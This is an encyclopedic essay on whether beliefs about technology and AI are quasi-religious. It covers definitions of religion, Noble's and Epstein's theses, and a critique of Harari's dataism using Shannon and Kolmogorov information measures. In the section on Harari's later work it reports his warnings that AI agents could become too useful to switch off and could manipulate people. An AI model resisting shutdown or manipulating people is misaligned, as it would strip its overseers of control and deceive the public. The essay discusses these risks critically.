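# Quasi-religious views of technological progress and their effects on AI development

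## What it means to call a belief about technology religious

Quasi-religious views of technological progress give technology roles that religions usually fill. People who hold them, many of whom are atheists, may treat data, computation or intelligence as the highest good, expect machines to end death and suffering, or believe that humanity has a duty to bring a greater mind into being. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls one such view dataism, which ranks things by what they contribute to data processing. Others include the hope that AI will become humanity's successor and the belief in a coming singularity, a point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can foresee life after it.

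Most of these views now centre on artificial intelligence, and the debate about them uses several specialised terms. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The newsletter writer Jurgen Gravestein points out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese company Baidu have all publicly made it a goal. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future, and some researchers think a superintelligence outside human control would pose one. *AI safety* is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. *Accelerationism* is the view that technology, especially AI, should be developed as fast as possible with little restraint.

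That vocabulary is not overtly religious. A person can expect AGI because of test results. Gravestein calls the belief that AGI will arrive within a decade or two "entirely faith-based", because science has not settled whether anyone can build it. But later evidence can still support or refute an unsettled forecast. "Religious" needs a definition if it is to mean more than "uncertain".

### Definitions by content and by function

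Scholars of religion define it in two main ways. *Substantive* definitions are based on what people believe in, such as gods, spirits, or a reality beyond the ordinary. *Functional* definitions are based on what beliefs and practices do for the people who hold them, such as binding them into a group or giving them something to live for.

In 1871, the anthropologist Edward Burnett Tylor gave the classic substantive definition of religion, which requires at least "belief in spiritual beings". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* traces how later scholars widened it. William James wrote in 1902 of an "unseen order" to which people should adjust themselves, and Clifford Geertz wrote in 1973 of "a general order of existence", which includes karma, the Dao and forms of Buddhism that have no god. James's wording could also cover a market or a state, since each is an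 unseen order of a kind. The philosopher Kevin Schilbrack therefore suggested the word "superempirical" for things that are neither empirical nor the product of anything empirical. This includes the Dao but excludes an economy, because people make it.

Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, emphasized the group in his 1912 account of religion. He argued that religion unites its adherents into a single moral community through beliefs and practices about sacred things, which they set apart and forbid. These things need not be gods. He did not count magic as religion, even when it involved spirits, because a magician's clients have no lasting bond with one another.

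In *What Faith Is*, the first chapter of *Dynamics of Faith* (1957), the theologian Paul Tillich defined faith as being "ultimately concerned", which means having one concern to which a person will subject all others. Such a concern comes with a demand for total surrender, a promise of total fulfilment, and a threat of exclusion from that fulfilment for anyone who disobeys. His main example was extreme nationalism, in which a person will sacrifice wealth, health, family, truth and justice to the nation and accept in return a share in its greatness, even if he dies for it. Tillich thought that many people in the West treated worldly success in the same way. He wrote that the object of the concern matters infinitely to the believer but makes no difference to the formal definition of faith.

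Tillich (1963), in *Christianity and the Encounter of the World Religions*, called fascism and communism quasi-religions. He rejected the more common term "pseudo-religions" as unfair because "pseudo" implies that the similarity to religion is intended and deceptive. He used "quasi" to mean that the similarity is genuine but unintended. He listed science among the things that people may make their ultimate concern. He did not think all such faiths equally good. He considered it idolatry to treat something finite as ultimate, and he expected this to end in deep disappointment.

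### How beliefs about AI fare

Most beliefs about AI are not religious in content. A superintelligence, if anyone builds one, will run on hardware that people designed. Because it will be a product of empirical things, it falls outside Schilbrack's term, however powerful it becomes.

The sociologist Stef Aupers found something closer to Tylor's spirits. Over four months in Silicon Valley in 2001, he held about 40 long interviews with people working on advanced computing. Programmers told him that complex software felt alive and unpredictable, and one software designer expected people to bargain with artificial intelligences as their ancestors had bargained with spirits. Looking back on this work in The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past*, Aupers concedes that such "AI animism" has no long tradition, institutions or established doctrine, that the evidence for it is anecdotal,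 and that conventional definitions of religion exclude it. He concludes that scholars need new concepts. They may, but if scholars redefine religion to include AI animism, the new definition cannot be evidence that AI animism is religious.

Beliefs about AI can come much closer to counting as religious when religion is defined by its function. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023, in a passage that Gravestein quotes, that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, led employees at the 2022 holiday party in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" At a leadership retreat the next year, he burned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, one that does not meet human objectives, to symbolise the company's commitment to its founding principles. These events involved no prayer, but they had a common rite, a shared purpose and an image of evil, which is a good part of what Durkheim looked for. The evidence is thin,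 because people chant at company parties for many reasons and the story rests on what a few employees told reporters. Tillich's test is harder to pass, because it depends on what those employees would have given up for AGI.

Functional tests of religion are too broad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars have used them to count nationalism, Marxism, capitalism and the following of celebrities as religions. A loose reading of Durkheim would also include football, since its supporters gather every week, sing together, keep relics and think of themselves as a community. Harari defines a religion as a system of norms and values based on belief in a superhuman order, as quoted in the blog post SelfAwarePatterns' *The superhuman order definition of religion* (2020). This excludes football, because nobody thinks its rules come from above humanity. But Harari still counts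 communism as a religion, while most people would call it a political ideology.

Harrison (2006), in *The Pragmatics of Defining Religion in a Multi-cultural World*, found the same trouble wherever she looked. A definition broad enough to cover belief, feeling and function together has nothing to exclude Marxism. If one adds a god to keep Marxism out, Theravada Buddhism goes out with it. She preferred to treat religions as a family whose members share many features, with no one feature common to all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple version with five features:

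- belief in superempirical beings or powers
- ethical norms
- rituals of worship
- benefits that participants expect from taking part
- a sense among participants of being a distinct community

A way of life with four or five of these features is clearly a religion, one with three is a borderline case, and one with two is what some scholars call a quasi-religion. An AI laboratory whose staff share an ethic, see themselves as a group apart and expect their work to bring them great good has three of the features, as does a trade union. A stricter version of the checklist requires the superempirical belief, which excludes both the laboratory and the union.

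Whether a belief about technology counts as religious therefore depends mostly on the definition chosen. According to the encyclopedia, a stipulated definition cannot be true or false, only more or less useful for a purpose. The functional approach is more useful for understanding how belief affects the building of AI, because what people put first, and what they will sacrifice for it, bears directly on what they do. Calling a view "quasi-religious" in Tillich's sense means that it resembles religion in this way, and leaves open whether the resemblance counts against it.

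### Noble's history of technology and salvation

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western technology developed within Christianity and never separated from it. Scialabba, in *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, a review of the book, stresses that Noble meant literally that technology and religion had "evolved together", and that he disowned casual comparisons, such as likening engineers to priests.

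Early Christian thinkers had seen the useful arts as at best a solace for fallen humanity. In the ninth century, the philosopher John Scotus Erigena argued that the mechanical arts could help people recover some of the godlike knowledge that Adam had possessed and humanity had lost sight of in the Fall. Benedictine monks took up watermills, windmills, clocks and forges. In the twelfth century, the monastic reformer Joachim of Fiore taught that knowledge would increase as the end of the world approached, which made invention a sign of the last age. Noble traced these two ideas, the recovery of a lost perfection and the nearness of the end, through Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton to nuclear weapons, space flight, genetic engineering and AI.

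Noble's modern examples include the astronaut Buzz Aldrin, who took communion on the Moon, and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined copying minds into computers and reckoned that with enough copies "our permanent death would be unlikely". The Frailest Thing's *The Religion of Technology* (2011) quotes at length from the introduction to Noble's book, where he wrote that people want more from their machines than convenience or even survival: "We demand deliverance." He thought technologies so often fail to meet basic human needs because the people behind them were aiming to escape those needs altogether.

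Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, suspects that Noble has the order backwards and that faith did not drive the inventions. In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' “The Religion of Technology”*, he argues that people wanted better tools anyway and then justified them in whatever terms their culture respected, which in medieval Europe meant Christian ones. He points out that the horse collar, the spread of windmills and new techniques of glass-making all came before Joachim. This objection is weaker than it looks, since Noble's account starts with Erigena, some three centuries before Joachim. Barnes's other objection is harder to answer. Noble quotes devout engineers and biologists without showing what proportion of their colleagues, or of the people who paid for the work, shared their beliefs.

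Stalder's review of *The Religion of Technology* adds that Noble treats all strands of Christianity as equal. Stalder finds the chapter on the atomic bomb the weakest of the modern ones, because the United States planned and organised the bomb under the pressure of a world war, which left little room for other motives. The same could hold for AI, where companies and governments race one another and large sums are at stake. *Of God and the Machine*, a review in the Los Angeles Times, does find the thesis helpful in explaining how Europe, well behind China in technology around the year 1000, had pulled ahead by the sixteenth century. That is a reason to take the idea seriously as history, but it is weak evidence about what motivates programmers today.

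### Epstein's comparison

Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, makes the comparison that Noble disowned. His book *Tech Agnostic* (2024) treats the whole culture of technology as a religion, with sects, hierarchies, prophets and visions of heaven and hell. In Publishers Weekly's *A Humanist's View on Faith in Technology*, he called its adoption the most significant mass conversion since the Roman emperor Constantine's.

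The case is strongest for beliefs about AI. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an article adapted from the book, Epstein finds parallels to a deity, hell and the hope of immortality. For the deity, he cites Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who registered a church for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". His example of hell is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from the online forum LessWrong in which a future superintelligence tortures those who failed to help bring it about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, banned discussion of it and said that it had done some readers psychological damage. Epstein's example of the hope of immortality is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who takes large numbers of pills and supplements every day to try to live until the machines he is waiting for arrive.

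In *The Weird Worship of Tech That Demands Serious Questioning*, Epstein treats phone use as the ritual for everyone else and urges people to stop "genuflecting to our black mirrors a hundred times a day". The comparison with religion is weaker here, because checking a phone is a habit that binds nobody into a moral community, and few people would call it the thing they live for.

The people in these stories may be half joking. Epstein answers this objection with the example of Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including death. Asked about the resurrection of the dead and the coming singularity, Cannon said that "in my mind they're the same thing". He is plainly sincere, but he was already religious, so his case shows that one person can hold both beliefs and doesn't tell us whether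 secular engineers are sincere.

Epstein also explains the likeness differently from Noble. He argues that humans evolved religious patterns to cope with their fear of death and their inability to control the future, and that these patterns return in other forms when the church is gone. Neither man tested his explanation, but if Epstein is right, similar hopes for AI should appear in countries with little Christian history, whereas on Noble's account they should be mostly a Western inheritance.

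### Four questions

A list of resemblances can go on for ever, and a long one proves little. Four questions make it easier to compare views as far apart as dataism and effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022 and defends accelerationism with arguments from physics and markets:

1. What do the holders value most?
2. What future do they promise?
3. What conduct do they demand, of themselves and of others?
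4. What did they do when they built AI or had a hand in governing it?

The first three questions follow Tillich's account of ultimate concern. The threat in his account belongs with the promise, since a promised future usually comes with a warning about who will miss it. The fourth question addresses Barnes's objection to Noble. People can use religious language about work they would have done anyway, for pay or to beat a rival, so what they say about AI is weak evidence of their motives. Better evidence would be a choice to give up something, such as money, a position or a lead over a competitor, that they would have had no reason to make without the belief.

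## Harari's account of dataism

The word "dataism" predates Harari's use of it and at first had a more modest meaning. In February 2013 the *New York Times* columnist David Brooks called "data-ism" the rising philosophy of the day. He listed its assumptions that people should measure whatever they can, that data filters out emotion and ideology, and that enough data will let people predict the future. Brooks was sceptical, though he praised data for exposing false intuitions. His first example was the belief that basketball players have hot streaks. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Amos Tversky and Robert Vallone had found that a player who has made six foul shots in a row is no more likely to make the seventh than if he had missed all six. In 2018 the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a subtle bias in the original research, and when they corrected it, they found evidence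 of hot streaks.

In *Datafication, dataism and dataveillance*, the media scholar José van Dijck (2014) thought that enthusiasts had forgotten that people have to interpret data before they can learn from it. One of her examples is a study of people who had searched online for "home mortgage". Six weeks later they were looking up insurance and taxes, after three months furniture, and after six months swimming pools and patio accessories. Van Dijck argued that this pattern, though it looks natural, reflects the researchers' unstated question of what new homeowners need to buy, and that advertisers have an obvious interest in the answer.

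Dataism, as van Dijck uses the term, combines a belief that numbers collected online give an objective picture of human behaviour with trust in the companies, government agencies and universities that collect them. She was writing soon after Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were drawing on records held by Facebook, Google and others, so people who had trusted one company with their data had in effect trusted all of these institutions. She called dataism a "widespread secular belief", but she also thought that people trusted the platforms "naively or unwittingly", and it is doubtful whether anyone can hold a creed unwittingly. In a European experiment she cites, fewer than a third of the subjects would pay extra to keep their data out of marketing. The others may have trusted the companies, or they may only have disliked paying.

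### From organisms to the Internet-of-All-Things

Harari turned dataism into a theory of the universe in *Homo Deus* (Hebrew 2015, English 2016). He presents it as a creed he sees forming around him, which he thinks readers should examine before accepting. Much of the last chapter, "The Data Religion", is in the voice of imagined Dataists, so a sentence that sounds like a recommendation is often Harari presenting their case.

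In *The Religion of Data*, an authorised excerpt from the chapter, Harari says that biologists since Darwin have come to see organisms as biochemical algorithms, while computer scientists since Alan Turing have learned to build better and better electronic ones. An algorithm is a methodical series of steps for calculating or deciding something. The argument is that if the same mathematical laws govern both kinds, no barrier in principle separates animals from machines, and people can expect electronic algorithms to decipher the biochemical ones and then outperform them.

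Harari then moves from single organisms to groups. Scientists describe beehives, forests and cities as systems that process data, and economists describe the economy as a way of gathering data about what people want and can do and turning it into decisions. He explains the end of the Cold War in these terms. Capitalism spread the processing among millions of buyers and sellers, and it beat a Soviet system that tried to do everything in one place. On this view the whole human species is one data-processing system in which each person is a chip, and history is the story of its improvement by four methods:

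1. **More processors.** A city of 100,000 people can compute more than a village of 1,000.
2. **More variety.** A peasant, a priest and a physician may arrive together at ideas that three hunter-gatherers would not.
3. **More connections.** Ten cities that trade with one another will invent more than ten isolated ones.
4. **Freer movement along the connections.** A road is of little use if robbers or a despot stop the travellers.

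In Harari's account, early migrations scattered people across the world and made them more varied, farming increased their numbers, writing and money connected them, and since about 1492 goods and ideas have moved ever more freely between continents. Harari offers no measure of how efficient the system was at any date, so it is hard to think of an event that would count against his account.

Dataists think the data-processing system should produce the Internet-of-All-Things, a network that would link every person, animal and object and might spread from the Earth through the galaxy. People would build this network but could not keep up with it, because human algorithms evolved on the African savannah. Harari writes that people retired horses instead of upgrading them when cars arrived, and that "perhaps it is time to do the same with Homo sapiens".

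Few people will agree to their own retirement because of an analogy with horses. Harari's Dataist has a better argument, which starts from something most people already believe about chickens:

1. Human beings are superior to chickens.
2. They are superior only because they take in more data and process it with better algorithms. Deeper feelings and greater intelligence, which people usually mention here, are themselves just better algorithms.
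3. Somebody could build a system that takes in more data than a human being and processes it better.
4. That system would therefore be superior to human beings in exactly the way that they are superior to chickens.

The argument is valid, and recent progress in AI makes its third premise easier to grant than it was in 2016. The second premise is the weak one. A person might think that human lives matter more because of what it is like to live them, or because humans can love one another and make plans, and might deny that "processing data" captures any of this. One could also reject the first premise and stop ranking lives by ability. Harari leans that way. Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, an interview about a later book, quotes his remark that modern industrial agriculture "might well be the greatest crime in history", which is hard to reconcile with the view that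 a chicken's poor data processing settles how humans may treat it. For Harari, the argument is at least partly a warning that if people justify their treatment of animals by their own superior intelligence, a more intelligent machine could justify its treatment of people in the same way.

### Whether organisms are algorithms

The second premise depends on the chapter's opening claim that organisms are algorithms. Harari tells readers that they may disagree with this claim, but that it is "current scientific dogma". *A Big History of the Future*, a critical review of *Homo Deus* in the Sydney Review of Books, disputes this. The reviewer associates part of the idea with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described natural selection as an algorithm, a simple procedure that produces well-adapted creatures when repeated often enough. Harari goes further. He describes a vending machine that follows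 fixed steps to make a cup of tea, and adds that the man who presses the button and drinks the tea is an algorithm too. According to the reviewer, this is Harari's own interpretive leap, which nobody else seems to have made, and he passes it off as the verdict of "the life sciences".

The reviewer is right about the leap but wrong that Harari made it alone. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled nerve cells as logical circuits, and since then many cognitive scientists have held that thinking is a form of computation. Philosophers such as Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor defended versions of this idea. But it remains one contested theory among several, and it applies only to minds, while Harari's examples include other things, such as tomatoes.

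Dataism also needs a much stronger claim than most of this research supports. A program that predicts an animal's behaviour does not show that the animal is running the program, any more than a weather forecast shows that the atmosphere is a computer. Even if brains do compute, computing might not be all they do, or all that matters about them. Dataists have to hold that everything valuable about an organism lies in its data processing, because only then could people replace it with a better processor without loss.

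Describing people purely as data processors might leave out experience. Nobody has explained how any amount of data processing produces the feeling of pain or the taste of tea. Harari himself stresses the difference between intelligence, the ability to solve problems, and consciousness, the ability to feel things, and he expects machines to become highly intelligent without feeling anything. If that can happen, the description is incomplete. At the end of *Homo Deus* he asks whether organisms really are just algorithms and whether intelligence is worth more than consciousness, and he calls for a critical examination of the Dataist dogma.

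Harari can therefore reply to the reviewer that he reported the dogma and then questioned it. I think that would only partly answer a complaint about tone, and the reviewer's complaint is that scientists are less unanimous about the dogma than Harari suggests. He also makes similar claims in his own voice. He told Nautilus that fear, anger and love are "in the end just a biochemical process", which a machine could diagnose like flu, and that science had shown free will to be a myth. When the interviewer objected that many scientists and philosophers disagree, he answered that they might disagree as private individuals, but that scientific journals had no place for the idea of free will.

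### The two commandments and Aaron Swartz

Harari thinks dataism began as a theory about how the world works and is turning into a religion, much as capitalism began as a theory about markets and became a belief in growth. In his account, dataists reason that life is the movement of information and that life is good, so information should move more. If information is the supreme value, two commandments follow. The first is to increase the flow of data by connecting to more media and by producing and consuming more information. The second is to connect everything else, including cars, refrigerators, chickens, trees, and people who don't want to be connected, because blocking the flow is the greatest sin.

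This leads to what Harari calls the first new value since the eighteenth century, freedom of information. As he uses the phrase, this freedom belongs to the information itself, whereas freedom of expression belongs to people and includes their right to keep their thoughts to themselves. A patient who refuses to share her medical records is exercising a right under the older ideal, but under the new one she is obstructing the flow of information.

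Harari calls the American programmer Aaron Swartz dataism's first martyr, someone who died for this value. As a teenager, Swartz helped develop RSS, a standard that lets readers follow many websites at once. In 2008 he published the "Guerilla Open Access Manifesto", which urged people with access to academic journals to copy and share the articles. He later downloaded millions of articles from JSTOR, a digital library of journals, through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network. Federal prosecutors charged him with crimes that could have brought decades in prison. In January 2013, before the trial, he killed himself at the age of 26.

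The reasons Swartz gave for taking risks to free information were about people. His manifesto objected that publishers were locking up humanity's scientific heritage and that children in poor countries could not read what students at rich universities could. He also worked with the journalist Kevin Poulsen on the software that became SecureDrop, which protects sources by letting them send documents to reporters without revealing who they are. Someone who thought that information itself had a right to circulate would have had no reason to build a tool that keeps some of it hidden. Swartz belongs to an older tradition that treats access to knowledge as a human right.

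### The missing Dataists

If Swartz was not a Dataist, it is unclear who was. An endnote to Harari's definition refers readers to several books, including Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010) and César Hidalgo's *Why Information Grows* (2015). Kelly writes that technology has tendencies of its own, which he mostly welcomes, and Hidalgo explains economic growth by the information that people build into products. Neither proposes replacing humans. In April 2013, two months after his first column on dataism, Brooks (2013) had already written in *What You'll Do Next* that most advocates of big data understood it as "a tool, not a worldview".

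After reading *Homo Deus*, the security analyst Daniel Miessler looked for earlier uses of the word "dataism". He reports in *Some thoughts on dataism* that he found so few he could not tell whether Harari had invented it. He also doubted that dataism threatens liberal humanism as Harari thinks, because people can believe that both data and they themselves are important. The physicist Albert-László Barabási adopted the name in 2022, but for a movement of artists who work with data.

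Dataism in Harari's full sense is therefore a construction. He combined assumptions from biology and computing with the habits of smartphone users, and worked out what someone who fully accepted all of it would believe. Historians often use constructions like this, and they can be useful. Feudalism is an example, since nobody in the Middle Ages professed it. But a historian of feudalism can point to lords and vassals who behaved as the model describes, and Harari's chapter has little evidence of that kind. The closest living believers are those who await the singularity, such as Ray Kurzweil, and Harari himself has said that dataism is "very close to singularity".

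The Humanist's *Harari Writes Like an Unreflective Theist* (2026) offers another explanation of why Harari finds religion in computer science, which is that he cannot look at the history of human thought as a humanist or an atheist would. But guesses about Harari's own faith do not show that his description is wrong. It would be better to criticize his definition of religion, which is broad enough to include communism and so easily includes belief in a cosmic flow of data.

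### How feelings lose their authority

Part of Harari's account would hold even if nobody professed dataism. In Noema's *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*, an interview about *Homo Deus*, he describes dataism as a shift in authority. People once found authority in gods, who passed it down to popes and kings. For the last two or three centuries they have found it in human feelings, whether those of voters in politics, customers in the market or individuals in ethics. Now they are handing authority to whoever has the most data and the computing power to analyse it. For example, someone unsure what to study or whom to marry asks Google or Facebook.

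Medicine is his main example of how this could happen without force. He expects people to wear sensors on or inside their bodies and to let a company or a government read them all day. When the first cancer cell began to multiply, someone at Google or the health authority would know and could stop it. The patient would still feel well, so she could benefit only by trusting the sensors over her own feelings. A few such successes would give her good reason to trust them again. Harari also expects that a villager in Colombia will soon have an AI doctor on a smartphone that is better than the human doctors the president of the United States had at the time. He concludes that in a contest between privacy and health, "health will win".

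The same sensors could serve a dictator. Harari told Noema that if a bracelet in North Korea registered a rise in blood pressure when its wearer looked at a picture of Kim Jong Un, "then that is the end of you". He also thought there was a good chance that the algorithms' superior wisdom would turn out to be a myth and that people would defer to them anyway. A bank already does this when it refuses a loan because "the algorithm said no" and cannot explain why.

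This argument has a gap, because people can trust an algorithm's advice without changing what they value. A patient who follows a program's advice on how to stay alive still wants to live, and people have long deferred to doctors without coming to value medicine above health. In *Homo Deus*, Harari answers that dataism would spread by promising health, happiness and power, and that these human aims might come to seem less important once algorithms were in charge. He expects people to become dependent on algorithms, and told Nautilus that those who have followed Google Maps for a couple of years no longer know their own city, so they cannot choose a route themselves even though they still have the right to. Such dependence is plausible, but dependent people can still care more about their own lives than about the flow of data. If someone then disregards their wishes, it will probably be the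 system's owner, who needs power over them but no particular belief about the universe. Harari moved towards this view in the same interview, where he called for regulation of who owns data.

### From dataism to the race for superintelligence

On 6 September 2016 Harari lectured on dataism at Trinity College, Cambridge, for the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Andrew Briggs responded, and the astronomer Martin Rees chaired the discussion. In the abstract of *The Rise of Data Religion* (Harari, 2016), he calls Silicon Valley, not the Middle East, the most interesting place in the world from a religious perspective. He describes a new religion that promises happiness, peace, prosperity and even eternal life "here on earth with the help of data-processing technology". He predicts that once an algorithm understands people better than they understand themselves, elections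 and free markets will become as obsolete as "rain dances and flint knives".

This version of the religion offers people more than the book's version, in which they end up like the horses. Harari connects the two by claiming that dataism attracts converts with human rewards and later disregards humans. He presented neither version as good news, but he could sound detached. Asked whether he wanted people to go along with these changes, he told Noema, "I'm not saying singularity or dataism are good." When the interviewer suggested that success would destroy human autonomy and dignity, he called that an open question. The Sydney Review of Books found that he neither welcomed nor lamented the rule of algorithms, and quoted his one suggestion for worried readers, that they were "welcome to think and behave in new ways".

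By the time of *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, Harari's tone and target had changed. He now argued against what he calls the naive view of information. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Gardels about the book, he describes this view as the belief, common in Silicon Valley, that information is truth, so that more information will bring more knowledge and eventually more wisdom. Harari thinks most information is junk. An accurate account of the Roman Empire takes years of Latin, Greek and archaeology, and the result is complicated and may be unwelcome, whereas anyone can invent a simple and flattering account in an afternoon. If both circulate freely, the invented one will usually prevail. He therefore thinks truth needs support from institutions, such as universities, courts and newspapers, that pay to look for it and can correct their own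 mistakes.

People who hold the naive view still want human beings to have knowledge, a goal the Dataists of *Homo Deus* had given up on. Their belief is weaker than Dataism and much more common. In an endorsement printed in the 2025 edition of Harari's *Nexus*, Bill Gates counts himself among those who "saw more information as always a good thing" and concedes that Harari was right and he was wrong.

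The new argument also undermines the fourth method of improving the human data processor, which is to let data move more freely. Social media did this for more people, but Harari told Gardels that the result was a setback rather than an advance. The companies set their algorithms to increase the time people spent on the platforms, and the algorithms promoted hatred, fear and greed because these worked best. Harari blames this for destabilising democracies. Researchers disagree about how much damage social media caused, but even a modest effect would show that a society can process more data and understand less.

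In *Homo Deus*, people hand their decisions to algorithms because the advice is good. In *Nexus*, Harari focuses more on what AI might do with that power. He describes AI as an agent that can make decisions by itself, unlike every earlier technology, which was a tool. He expects millions of "AI bureaucrats" inside banks, armies and hospitals, rather than a robot rebellion, and thinks they will be too numerous and too useful for anyone to switch off. In October 2025 he signed a public statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. In July 2026 he warned in *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026) that AI could be "a great manipulative psychopath".

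Harari's description of the believers has also changed. In 2016 they were most of the scientific establishment and, in practice, anyone with a phone. By September 2026 he was talking about a much smaller group. In *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia les resultan irrelevantes* (Abe, 2026), an interview in the Spanish newspaper *Hoy*, he said that the big technology companies regard compassion, empathy and democracy as irrelevant. The following month, in a public conversation included in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he recommended using existing AI in medicine and transport and said of the race to superintelligence, "It is ideological, almost religious. It is unsafe."

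Harari also returned to his comparison with chickens, telling the audience that no less intelligent being has ever controlled a more intelligent one and that "chickens don't control humans". Ten years earlier, he had used the comparison to ask whether a better data processor would deserve to replace people. Now he used it to make an argument about control, which does not depend on data having value. The comparison does not prove his point, because knowledge and command do not always go together. Harari himself had told Gardels that nuclear physicists usually take their orders from experts in ideology, although physicists and politicians are much closer in ability than people and chickens.

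Harari gave no evidence in that conversation that faith drives the race, and the companies also have financial and competitive motives. But the accusation is easier to test than the one in *Homo Deus* because it concerns a small number of people who run known companies, and many of them have written down what they believe.

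## Whether information can be the highest good

Harari's two commandments follow only if information is the supreme value. One can test this premise, without finding anyone who accepts it, by asking what a world with as much information as possible would contain. The answer depends on which of the two standard mathematical measures of information one uses.

### Two measures of information

Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, published the older measure in 1948. He treated a message as a choice among possible messages, and the less likely the message, the more information it carries. An outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and an event with a chance of one in 1,024 carries ten. The average over everything that a source might send is its *entropy*:

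$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the *i*-th possible message. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits per toss, because an observer can nearly always predict the result. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of this measure because he wanted to know how much a telephone line could carry, which doesn't depend on what the messages mean.

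Shannon's entropy describes a source whose probabilities are known. In the 1960s the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a measure for a single object. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string *x* of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest program that makes a given computer *U* print *x*:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the program *p* in bits. A million repetitions of "01" have a very low complexity, since one line of code prints them all. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list, because there are too few short programs to go round. For strings of any given length, fewer than one in 1,024 has a program that is more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

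### Static and Beethoven

Harari's Dataists regard Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, a stock-market bubble and the flu virus as patterns of data flow. Suppose one of them wants a compact disc to hold as much information as possible. A CD stores 44,100 samples a second for each of two stereo channels, at 16 bits per sample, which makes 44,100 × 16 × 2 = 1,411,200 bits per second. If a fair coin decides every bit, the CD plays static. The static has a Shannon entropy of 1,411,200 bits per second, the most the format allows, and its Kolmogorov complexity is almost certainly about the same.

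A recording of an orchestra contains much less information than static of the same length, because each sample resembles the one before it, notes last, and themes come back. Lossless compression can commonly shrink orchestral music to around half its size, but it can't shrink static. Part of what remains of the music is hiss from the microphones and the hall. Half an hour of Beethoven fills about 2.5 billion bits on the disc, and someone who cared only about the amount of information there would record static over it. They would also prefer a library of randomly typed pages to a library of books.

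### Attempts at repair

A defender of information as the highest good could count only *meaningful* information, which excludes static, but would still have to say which truths matter and to whom. A message has meaning only for someone who can understand it, and many meaningful truths, such as the number of hairs on a particular dog, are worth very little to anyone. The philosopher Kenneth Himma, in *There's something about Mary* (2004), considers the defender's best case, that people seek some knowledge for its own sake. Mathematicians badly wanted to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true, though nobody expected a practical use for the answer. Himma replies that this may show that having knowledge is good for beings like us, but it doesn't show that anyone owes anything to the knowledge itself, just as people who value happiness have no duties to happiness.

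The physicist Charles Bennett offered a measure that avoids any mention of a reader. The *logical depth* of a string is the time that a computer needs to produce it from a program of nearly the shortest possible length:

$$D_s(x) = \min\{\,T(p) : U(p) = x,\ |p| \le K(x) + s\,\}$$

Here $T(p)$ is the running time of the program and *s* is the number of extra bits allowed. Static is shallow because its shortest program just prints it, and endless repetition is shallow too. A genome is presumably deep, since it preserves the results of billions of years of trial and error, and a symphony is probably deeper than static. But the smallpox genome also has a long history, and doctors were right to eradicate the virus. A computer could also scramble a number a trillion times, write down the result, and repeat this until the disc was full. If no shortcut exists, the disc would be extremely deep, but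 nobody would want it.

A third proposal is to count only *useful* computation. Computers make enormous numbers of guesses every second to keep Bitcoin running, and whether this is useful depends on what one thinks of Bitcoin. Computation is useful for some purpose, and the value lies in that purpose.

A defender could answer that the purposes are themselves information processing, because brains compute love, understanding and the enjoyment of music. Even if that is true, the defender has singled out a few kinds of processing as good and needs a reason for the choice. Music consists of changes in air pressure, but loving music does not mean valuing larger changes in air pressure, such as those in a gale.

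### From "is" to "ought"

In 1740 David Hume remarked that writers on morality tended to describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how they ought to be. Premises that only describe the world do not entail a conclusion about what people should do without a further premise about value. The claim that the universe consists of data flows is a description. If it is true, it is true of both a library and the fire that burns it down, so it gives nobody a reason to put the fire out.

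Harari's Dataists start from the value premise that life, as a movement of information, is good. But even if all life is a movement of information, something can move a great deal of information without being alive, as junk email does.

Hume's gap between facts and values does not show that information is worthless, because every ethical theory starts from a claim about value that its supporters cannot derive from neutral facts, or can derive only in ways that other philosophers dispute. People who start from the claim that suffering is bad can at least appeal to what suffering feels like. But anyone who treats information as the highest good has to explain why random static, which carries more information by Shannon's measure than a meaningful signal of the same length, is not better than the meaningful signal.

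### Floridi's information ethics

The philosopher Luciano Floridi's *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope* (2008) builds on the branch of environmental ethics that gives every living thing some worth of its own and treats suffering as the basic evil. Floridi replaces life with existence, and suffering with what he calls entropy, and he does not measure worth by counting bits. On his view, stones, paintings, dead ancestors and future generations all have a claim to respect, though the claim may be minimal and other considerations can override it.

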